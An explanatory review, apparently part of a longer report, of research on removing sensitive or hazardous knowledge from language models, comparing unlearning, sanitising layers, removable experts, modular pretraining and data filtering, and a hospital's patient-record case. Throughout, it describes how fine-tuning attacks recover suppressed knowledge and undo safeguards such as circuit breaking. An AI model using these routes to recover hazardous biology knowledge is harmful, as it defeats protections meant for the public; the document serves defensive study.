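In a relearning test, researchers train a model further after unlearning and measure how much of the forgotten knowledge returns. In early versions, they trained it on the forgotten material and counted the steps until the model knew it again. The results were hard to interpret because the training could have taught the model the facts again.

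*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a test that distinguishes recovering old knowledge from learning it anew. It uses facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After the model has unlearned all of them, the tester retrains it on four-fifths of the facts and asks about the remaining fifth. The retraining facts give no help in guessing the held-out ones, so if accuracy on the held-out facts rises, the information must already have been in the weights. The retraining probably undoes a general tendency to avoid answers of this kind.

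Their definition of removal is correspondingly strict. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, a model that had truly lost the date should have ended up with the same weights, apart from chance variation in training. In mathematical terms, the mutual information between the final weights and the date should be zero.

They tested three ways of changing the weights of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. RMU scrambles activations on the text to be forgotten. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. The facts tested were the years of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from MMLU, and hazardous knowledge from WMDP with overlapping questions removed. In each case, they trained on 628 questions and tested on 157.

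The main measure was the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after the further training, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. This rate was at least 88% for all three methods and all three kinds of knowledge, provided that unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on retained questions by no more than 5%.

That figure slightly overstates the recovery because the questions are multiple-choice. If the original model scores 70%, a model that only guesses has a recovery rate of 36%. A rate of 88% then means a score of about 62%, which is still roughly four-fifths of the original model's accuracy above guessing.

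More aggressive unlearning did not help much. Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the event dates so strongly that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, the level of guessing. Further training still brought back much of the accuracy on the held-out dates, which suggests that the model had kept much of the knowledge RMU was meant to remove.

### Knowledge from fine-tuning

The hospital's problem concerns knowledge from fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results for such knowledge look better at first. They fine-tuned the model on randomly generated names and birthdays, then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was under 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but it stayed high for RMU. As a control, they gave the further training to a model that had never seen the birthdays. Its best score on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, which confirms that the training facts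 give little information about the others.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that unlearning can reverse. If so, the good result probably doesn't apply to a sanitising layer, because the layer leaves the fine-tuned weights frozen, so it cannot reverse those changes.

Another of their experiments is closer to adding a sanitising layer. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays, until the model answered 98% correctly. They then froze that half and trained only the second half to hide some of the birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the hidden birthdays and was 82% on the others. After further training on some of the hidden birthdays, accuracy on the rest of them quickly rose to 83%.

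In this experiment the knowledge was certainly still in the frozen half, as it would be with a sanitising layer on a frozen base model, and the test found it. But the second half consisted of the model's own layers, and an added layer that filters the residual stream more thoroughly might give a different result.

The experiment matters most for services that let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its files, because these customers cannot detach the layer but can train the model further. Before launch, the provider could run Deeb and Roger's test by splitting the patients whose records were suppressed into two groups and checking whether training on one group's records makes the model recall the other's. Patient records are harder to test than event dates because patients on the same ward share doctors, treatments and sometimes surnames, so the model might infer some details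 of one group from the other. The provider would therefore need to run the same test on a model that never saw any of the records, as a control.

A model that passes the test may still have the knowledge. Deeb and Roger expect that training on some facts would not bring back the rest if each fact were hidden in a different part of the model. Their test also doesn't apply to skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

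### One shared inhibitor or several

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* that these recoveries happen because ordinary unlearning leaves the knowledge in place and adds a single "inhibitor" mechanism that suppresses all of it. Training on any part of the forgotten material would then switch off the inhibitor and bring back the rest as well.

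To test the idea, they tried to give a model several inhibitors. "Layered" here refers to successive stages of training, and they added no layers to the model. They divide the forget set into parts, for example A, B and C:

1. The model unlearns A while retaining B and C.
2. It unlearns A and B while retaining C.
3. It unlearns all three.

At the first stage, the model needs an inhibitor that acts on A but not on B or C. Later training on C should switch off only the inhibitor that covers C, so A should stay suppressed.

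They applied this to Zephyr-7B and the WMDP questions, using RMU at each stage. The table shows percentage accuracy on one part after further training on another, with either multiple-choice questions or raw text on the subject.

| Trained on | Tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, raw text | Layered RMU, raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43 | 26 | 50 | 36 |
| B | A | 41 | 31 | 48 | 44 |
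| A | B | 41 | 40 | 45 | 49 |
| A | C | 45 | 50 | 49 | 54 |

The barrier worked in only one direction. Training on C no longer restored much of A, but training on A restored slightly more of C than it did with ordinary RMU. One-way protection is of limited use because a developer cannot choose which part of the material an outsider will have. A layered version of another method, which lowers the probability of the original answers, gave weaker protection in both directions.

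Raw text was also a stronger test than questions. After training on C, accuracy on A was 36% with raw text and 26% with questions, so a developer who tested only with questions would have overestimated the barrier's strength.

The scores before the further training suggest that even A was still in the model. The layered model scored 15% on about 245 questions on A, well below the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so it may have been recognising correct answers and avoiding them. It could also have scored low by habitually choosing one letter that was rarely correct. Training on C then raised accuracy on A by 11 points in the layered model and 16 in the ordinary one. Qian and colleagues count only the gains above 25%, which makes the difference between the models look much larger.

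All of these experiments changed existing weights, but if the explanation is right, it should also apply to a sanitising layer that a developer trains once on the whole forget set, because such a layer is almost by construction a single inhibitor. Training separate layers in stages might produce several inhibitors, but someone with the model's files could remove them all. The method also takes more computing and careful tuning, and Qian and colleagues expect it to work poorly with many parts because the model must learn to tell every pair apart.

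In the simplest experiments, with points on a plane, recovery was easier when the parts overlapped more. If language models behave similarly, a forget set of patients with similar illnesses would be hard to protect this way.

### Answers that form at different depths

Even with no further training, a layer at one fixed depth may miss some of the knowledge. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) investigated where in a language model an answer forms. They used two copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. One was trained on all of TOFU's invented authors, and the other, the retrained model, was trained without the ten to be forgotten.

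The researchers gave both copies of the model the same question and the beginning of the answer. At one layer, they replaced the retrained copy's activation for the latest token with the other copy's, then let the retrained copy finish the computation and predict the next token.

Without a transplant, the retrained model predicted 61% of the tokens correctly. It could do this without knowing the authors because it was shown the correct answer up to each token, and many of the next words were easy to guess. With a transplant, it predicted all of the tokens correctly. The retrained model's weights could not have supplied the missing facts, so they must have come from the transplanted activation.

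This is stronger evidence than most earlier transplant experiments give, because if the receiving model already stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, a transplant may only help it retrieve that fact. The 100% figure is less informative than it looks, since a transplant at the last layer leaves little more than the final classifier to run and succeeds almost automatically. The earliest layer at which the transplant starts to work is the more important finding.

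Kim and colleagues define the boundary for each token as the earliest layer where the transplant works and continues to work at every later layer. The model is still forming the answer before this boundary, and the layers after it only turn the answer into words, which a model that never learned the fact can do equally well. The boundary varied widely between inputs.

For some inputs, the answer forms before the middle of the model, so a sanitising layer there would have to remove a finished answer from the residual stream. For others, the answer forms later, and blocks after the layer may still complete it from other cues. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that adapters in the last six blocks of a small model suppressed little. Putting adapters in several blocks, as they do, should cover more inputs than using one.

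Applying this to added layers is an inference, because Kim and colleagues' method, TULIP, changes existing weights. TULIP estimates the boundary for each token to be forgotten by applying the model's final classifier to the activation at every layer and finding the layer from which the correct token remains the top prediction. It then trains the model so that the activation at that layer no longer points towards the token.

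Applying the same training objective at one fixed layer for all inputs instead gave lower forget quality (the p-value from comparing a model with the retrained one), whichever layer was used. Among the fixed layers, forget quality was highest near the second-last. However, an objective at a late layer can change all the weights before it, whereas an added layer only changes activations at its own position, so this result does not mean that a sanitising layer belongs there.

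Choosing the layer separately for each input also improved other methods, raising RMU's forget quality from 0.09 to 0.39 when the model had to forget ten authors. TULIP averaged 0.89 over three runs, compared with 0.54 for the best competing method. The TULIP model also gave more natural answers. When asked for the name of a geology author from Karachi, it gave the same wrong name as the retrained model, while several other methods still produced the correct one.

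The results on hazardous biology were weaker. Accuracy on it fell from 64.7% to 37.0%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 58.9% to 52.8%. The version of RMU that Gandikota and colleagues tested did better on both, though Kim and colleagues used different training data.

In their main robustness tests, they reworded the questions or stored the weights less precisely, but did not train the model further. Forget quality stayed at 0.81 with reworded questions. Storing each weight in 8 bits did no harm, but storing it in 4 bits lowered forget quality to 0.30. They think the edit is too localised to survive 4-bit rounding. A small adapter merged into the weights could have the same problem, while a separate adapter could stay at full precision when the developer compresses the rest of the model.

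### Knowledge in the token embeddings

Relearning may also be easy because most methods leave the token embeddings alone. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* tests this with EMBER, a method that edits the embeddings directly. Related tokens such as "Hogwarts" and "wand" tend to share directions in embedding space. EMBER breaks the embeddings down into such directions, keeps those that mostly belong to the concept's own tokens, and subtracts them:

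$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta\sum_{i\in C} y_{i,t}\,z_i .$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, $C$ is the set of directions tied to the concept, $z_i$ is one of those directions and $y_{i,t}$ is how much of $z_i$ the token contains. With $\delta = 1$, EMBER removes exactly the part it found, and larger values of $\delta$ often worked better.

The experiments covered 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, the Second World War and cannabis. After erasing a concept, the researchers trained the model on a few paragraphs about it and tested it with multiple-choice questions. The erasure methods were RMU and CRISP, each with and without EMBER. CRISP trains a model to suppress selected features of a sparse autoencoder. The table shows accuracy on the concept before and after the further training.

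| Model | Method | Without EMBER, before → after | With EMBER, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | RMU | 22.8 → 70 | 22.2 → 47 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | CRISP | 36.9 → 76 | 26.9 → 52 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | RMU | 43.4 → 56 | 29.9 → 47 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | CRISP | 32.9 → 55 | 29.2 → 42 |

RMU on Llama gives the clearest comparison. Both versions had similarly low scores at first, but after the further training one scored 70% and the other 47%. An ordinary question-answering test would not have shown this difference. On Gemma, RMU's final score was lower with EMBER only because it started lower, and it rose slightly more with EMBER than without it.

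The most robust combination paired EMBER with a method that finds and removes similar directions in the feed-forward networks. With this combination, Llama scored 29.1% before the further training and 35% afterwards, compared with 84.4% for the original model.

These tests are less strict than Deeb and Roger's. If the training paragraphs answer some of the questions, part of the regained accuracy is new learning, and a model with damaged embeddings might learn more slowly. Slower learning would make recovery harder, but it wouldn't show that the knowledge was gone.

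The edits needed to be in the right direction. On Llama, EMBER alone lowered concept accuracy to 45.8%. Adding random noise to the same tokens' embeddings left it at 76.9%, and replacing them with an average embedding left it at 69.6%.

EMBER changed at most 174 of Llama's tokens for any concept, about 0.14% of its vocabulary. The damage was mostly limited to words closely tied to the concept. After the researchers erased Valentine's Day with the combined method, Llama could still describe the scent of a rose, but it fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film.

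The researchers edited only existing weights, so the lesson for sanitising layers is again an inference. An adapter on the output of a feed-forward network doesn't change what the embeddings add to the residual stream, and further training could presumably use that to recover the knowledge. A developer could add a layer straight after the embeddings to subtract the same directions as EMBER. The model's outputs would match EMBER's, but the original embeddings would remain in the file.

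This would probably help more with hazardous biology than with the hospital's patients, because technical terms about pathogens have distinctive tokens, whereas a patient's name usually consists of tokens that also appear in many other people's names. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* acknowledges that embeddings may be a poor target for very narrow or rare concepts, and most patients are both narrow and rare concepts to a language model.

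## Comparisons with taking the knowledge out of the weights

The recovery tests in the previous section succeed because the weights still hold the sensitive knowledge. A developer who can change the weights can try to remove the knowledge from the finished model, confine it to separate parts of the model during training, or train the model without it. These approaches differ greatly in cost and in how well they hold up under further training.

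### Resetting the last layer

Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs*, address almost the same problem as the hospital's. In their case, a hospital has fine-tuned a model on its own records and wants to share it with other medical centres. Their method, SANI, first resets a random half of the neurons in the model's last layer. It then trains the model on the same records again, but without training it to predict any word on a blacklist of names and other identifiers. BERT, for instance, learns by filling in hidden words, so SANI hides only words that aren't on the blacklist and leaves the blacklisted ones visible as context.

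They fine-tuned BERT, which has 110 million weights, on 928 discharge summaries for 64 passes, then ran SANI for 13 more, using about a fifth of the original compute. Their privacy score is 1 if the model predicts none of the identifiers. One pass of SANI raised the score by about 0.3. By the end, it was close to 1, and the model filled in words as accurately as it had before the reset. Further training without the reset raised the score by only 0.2 after one pass and left more identifiers exposed at the end. The results for GPT-2 were similar.

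The averages may hide a problem for individual patients. In another test, Boutet and Magnana blacklisted 380 words from books in BERT's original training data. The model produced these words 470,000 times before the first pass, 60,000 times after it and 30,000 times after the second. But it produced very rare words slightly more often than before, and most patients' names are probably rare in a hospital's records too.

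SANI leaves no separate part for an outsider to remove, but the reset affects only the last layer, so the earlier layers may keep much of what they learned about the patients. Boutet and Magnana measured only which words the models predicted, and a relearning test might recover more information than those predictions revealed. The method also needs the original records with every identifier marked, which a hospital that bought its model from a vendor would not have.

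### Moving the knowledge into removable experts

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. Each block contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) use this structure to collect hazardous knowledge in experts that a developer can delete. They tested their method, REX, on Intern-S2, Qwen3.5 (35 billion weights) and Gemma 4 (26 billion).

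REX adds eight new experts to every block. These start as copies of the experts that the model uses much more for hazardous text than for general text, and REX scales the originals down to between 30% and 70% of their strength. During training, hazardous text can update only the new experts, while general text updates only the old ones, with the new ones switched off. Both kinds of text update the routers, with penalties that steer hazardous tokens towards the new experts and general tokens away from them. In four of the six experiments, the new experts did not change during training, so any hazardous knowledge they contributed was already in the copies, and training changed only the routing and the old experts.

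Deleting the new experts removed less knowledge than the design might suggest. On Qwen3.5, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 83.2% to 62.9%, which left about two-thirds of the original margin above guessing. The deletion was at least selective, since Intern-S2 scored 64.3% after Jin and colleagues deleted its new experts, but 78.9% after they deleted the same number of randomly chosen old ones.

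Some hazardous knowledge remains in the old experts, and some is in attention and other weights that the relocation never changes. A sanitising layer faces the same difficulty, since it can act only on what passes through it. Jin and colleagues therefore add a cleanup, which is a light version of RMU:

1. They delete the new experts and the router weights that select them, but keep a copy of both.
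2. They choose an early layer to monitor, such as layer 9 in Qwen3.5, and draw a random direction $u$ that stays fixed.
3. On hazardous text, they train the model to move its activation $h$ at that layer towards $cu$, where $c$ is a large number (300 for Qwen3.5). This replaces meaningful activations with much the same useless one.
4. On general text, they train it to keep the activation close to $h_0$, its value before the cleanup.
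5. They change only feed-forward weights in a few early layers, 7 to 9 in Qwen3.5. The routers, attention and embeddings stay frozen.

The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous}}\lVert h - cu\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{general}}\lVert h - h_0\rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly to protect general text.

The table gives percentage accuracy on hazardous biology. "Fine-tuning" means training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which the researchers had removed the life-science material.

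| Treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Deletion only | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Cleanup only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Deletion, cleanup | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Cleanup only, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Deletion, cleanup, then fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Deletion and cleanup, with the experts put back for fine-tuning and then deleted again | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

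The cleanup lowered accuracy by 30 to 37 points, more than the deletion had. But fine-tuning brought Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 back to 63.0% and 64.6%, almost exactly their scores before the cleanup (62.9% and 64.3%). The simplest explanation is that the deletion had removed some knowledge and the cleanup had only suppressed the rest. On Gemma 4, part of the cleanup's effect survived fine-tuning.

To get the best results after fine-tuning, shown in the last row, the developer has to put the deleted experts back, fine-tune the complete model, and delete them again before release. Jin and colleagues think this works because the router sends tokens related to the hazardous subject to those experts, which then absorb most of the related changes. An outsider who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts, so the row above better indicates what would happen if they fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning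 on hazardous text instead of ordinary instructions would probably recover more of the removed knowledge.

REX also needs more training than a small adapter. On Qwen3.5, moving the biology knowledge took about 273 million tokens of training before the cleanup began. Deletion and cleanup together lowered its MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall in MMLU, although they make up only 15% of the questions. However, REX gives the developer two versions of one model. Putting the experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its score on hazardous biology from 32.4% to 80.8%, so a vetted laboratory could use the complete version.

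### Building removable modules in from the start

REX has to separate knowledge that training has already mixed together. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, try to prevent the mixing. Their method, GRAM, comes from the research company AE Studio, working with Anthropic. Before training begins, it adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every feed-forward network. The network then computes

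$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$ and $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module is on and always learns from them, while the shared weights learn from only some of those batches. General text always updates the shared weights, and sometimes a random module is on too, so that the model learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology module or leave it on for a trusted user. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible combinations of modules.

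Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio to measure what a model has lost. A ratio of 0.6 on some subject means the model predicts text about it as well as an ordinary model, trained on everything, did after 60% of its training. The ratio stays above zero even if the model was never trained on the subject, because general knowledge of English also helps to predict the text.

In their first experiment, they trained a model with 26 million weights on two million synthetic children's stories in 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered data. The data for one model contained none of the four topics, and the data for each of the others contained one. GRAM's average ratio on the topics it was supposed to keep was 0.95, compared with 0.96 for filtering. With only the module for alien encounters on, its ratio for stories about deadlines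 was 0.61. The corresponding filtered model, which was not trained on those stories, scored 0.65.

They then trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. The shared weights learned from half the batches on these subjects. GRAM's results were still close to those of filtering on general text and on both the kept and removed subjects. GRAM used the same training compute as one ordinary model, whereas filtering needed five runs.

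Separating the knowledge early made it harder to recover than unlearning it after training. MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to give uncertain predictions on the forget set, also made the model perform badly on the removed subjects at first. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of the removed material then reversed most of this effect, while GRAM resisted about as well as filtering. This was a small attack, and Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data would partly recover the knowledge from any of these models.

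LoRA did about as well as GRAM in the main comparison. The base model was trained without the sensitive subjects and frozen, and then an adapter was trained on each subject. Removing one of these adapters takes the knowledge away, whereas removing a sanitising adapter brings it back. A hospital could use the same design by keeping patient records out of a general model and training only an adapter on them, which never leaves the hospital. It would have to do this from the beginning, though, and removing one patient's data from the adapter would still require unlearning.

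GRAM kept its performance on virology when all four modules were on, while combining several LoRA adapters made predictions worse. GRAM also handled missing labels better. When half of the training data had no label, filtering and LoRA treated that half as general text, so the shared weights learned its sensitive parts. GRAM ran with all its modules on for unlabelled data, and most of the sensitive learning seems to have gone into the module that already specialised in the subject. Its ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA.

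In further experiments with models from 50 million to five billion weights, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. The relative gap in performance between kept and removed subjects also widened as the models grew, but Roland and colleagues point out that in absolute terms the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. They measured how well the models predict text and did not test them on practical tasks. They also do not know how later instruction training would affect the separation.

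### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

Those experiments used filtered models mainly for comparison. In *Deep Ignorance* (first released in 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) used filtering itself as the safeguard. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list they had compiled from the WMDP biology papers, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. A weaker version used a small classifier in the final training stage to put back flagged documents that looked harmless.

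Always choosing the longest answer gives 46% on the original biology questions, so scores in the forties elsewhere, including some of those for REX, are hard to interpret. The filtering study therefore also used two versions of the test that are harder to game. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strongly filtered one 35.4%. In the other version, the model never sees the options together, and the tester compares how likely the model finds each answer. The unfiltered model scored 36.3% on this version and the strongly filtered one 24.4%, where guessing would give about 25%. Filtering barely changed the average score on four general benchmarks, which went from 56.1% to 55.5%.

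O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on the WMDP biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted far longer than models with circuit breaking, the strongest defence they could find for already trained models. Circuit breaking is close to a sanitising layer. It trains low-rank adapters at six depths of the model to keep activations from harmless text unchanged and to move those from hazardous text to right angles with the originals. Even training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

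O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, and anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training material, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That obstacle is smaller for knowledge that anyone can download in bulk.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for the training run, but it only helps a developer who is about to train a model. Applying it to an existing model means repeating the whole run, which took about $3 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations here and would take far more for a leading model. The developer also has to decide before training what to leave out, whereas a sanitising layer can be added afterwards, for example when a patient withdraws consent a year later.

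### Suppressing the knowledge while the model trains

A model trained on filtered data can still learn part of a subject from documents the filter missed, and an attacker can teach it the rest. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) try to slow that teaching in *DETER*. They remove the documents most related to medicine from the training data, up to 20% of all tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical of the removed documents, so that the model gets worse at predicting them. They use medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because small models can learn a measurable amount of it.

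They attacked each finished model by fine-tuning it on articles from PubMed, a medical database, until it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions. Token filtering hides individual medical words instead of removing whole documents. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to the filtered model after training.

| Model size (weights) | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering and RMU | DETER |
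|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, DETER made the attack take about 20 times as long as filtering did. It needed only about 2% more computing, but a third to a half more memory. Performance on general text hardly changed, but the model became somewhat worse at biology, the neighbouring subject.

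The scores before the attack did not predict how well each method would resist it. In a model with 521 million weights, RMU lowered medical test scores slightly more than DETER did, yet an attacker needed only a tenth as much text to undo its effect. Glarou and Jaggi saw the same pattern within DETER, their own method. DETER normally keeps separate running averages of the gradients for ordinary training and for suppression. When the two shared these averages, suppression looked far stronger at the end of training, but nearly all of the extra effect disappeared within the first few steps of the attack.

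Two million tokens is still very little, about 0.01% of what the largest model trained on, and further training undid the suppression in every model in the study. The figure isn't directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two papers measure different things. *DETER* measures how well a model predicts medical articles, which can improve with little text as the model picks up their vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* tests whether a model can answer expert questions about pathogens, which requires particular facts. The models in *DETER* were also much smaller, so matching an unfiltered model was easier. Nobody has yet tested the method on hazardous knowledge or on models of the size people use. Glarou and Jaggi also leave open why it works. The models may contain less medical knowledge, or the suppression may have arranged their activations in a way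 that makes the subject slow to learn.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Removing knowledge from the weights, even perfectly, doesn't stop a model from using what it reads. Many AI systems can search the web, and a user can paste a scientific paper into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the summaries of biology papers. With the summary in the prompt, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered model, even though they had never learned the facts in training.

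Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models mostly stopped them from answering correctly when the answer was in the prompt. The adapters act on activations, and an activation about a pathogen can be much the same whether the information came from the weights or from the prompt. The two defences complement each other because filtering holds up better against further training, while circuit breaking protects against material in the prompt. The combination did better across the various attacks than either defence alone.

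This is the best experimental argument for acting on activations, but it supports sanitising layers only when the attacker cannot change the model. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and also supplied the summaries, every defence failed, including the combination. The argument therefore applies to a model behind a service whose users can neither download nor fine-tune it, and applies much less to one whose files are public.

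The effect also depends on the design of the layer. Circuit breaking changes whole activations, but attention could bypass Wang and colleagues' null-space adapter by copying an answer from the prompt directly into the residual stream. Gated layers might do better because a detector can respond to a subject wherever it comes from, but their developers tested them mainly on knowledge that the models had already learned. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests on one family of models without instruction training. Nobody has shown that the effect holds when a capable model can search repeatedly and combine what it finds.

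This protection would be a drawback for some users. A vaccine researcher may want a summary of the kind of paper that circuit breaking makes unreadable to the model. The hospital needs to remove what the model learned about a patient in training while still letting it use that patient's current file. Filtering and retraining suit this purpose better than a layer that treats both alike.

### What developers report using

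AI companies mostly rely on safeguards that leave the model's knowledge in place. Roland and colleagues list refusal training, classifiers that detect and reject dangerous requests, and restrictions on who can use which model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* (2026) describes how the company trains its Claude models to refuse harmful requests and uses separate classifiers to screen inputs and outputs. A determined attacker may still get past these defences, so the company is interested in controlling what a model knows.

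Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and says it isn't sure it ever will. Developers have probably made more use of filtering. Anthropic has also researched filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, although none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how well it worked.

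None of these accounts mentions a sanitising layer in a deployed product. They cover only a few large developers, and a hospital or bank that added such a layer to its own model might never disclose it. But the companies with the most reason to suppress hazardous knowledge describe putting filters outside the model, where they can update a classifier without changing the model.
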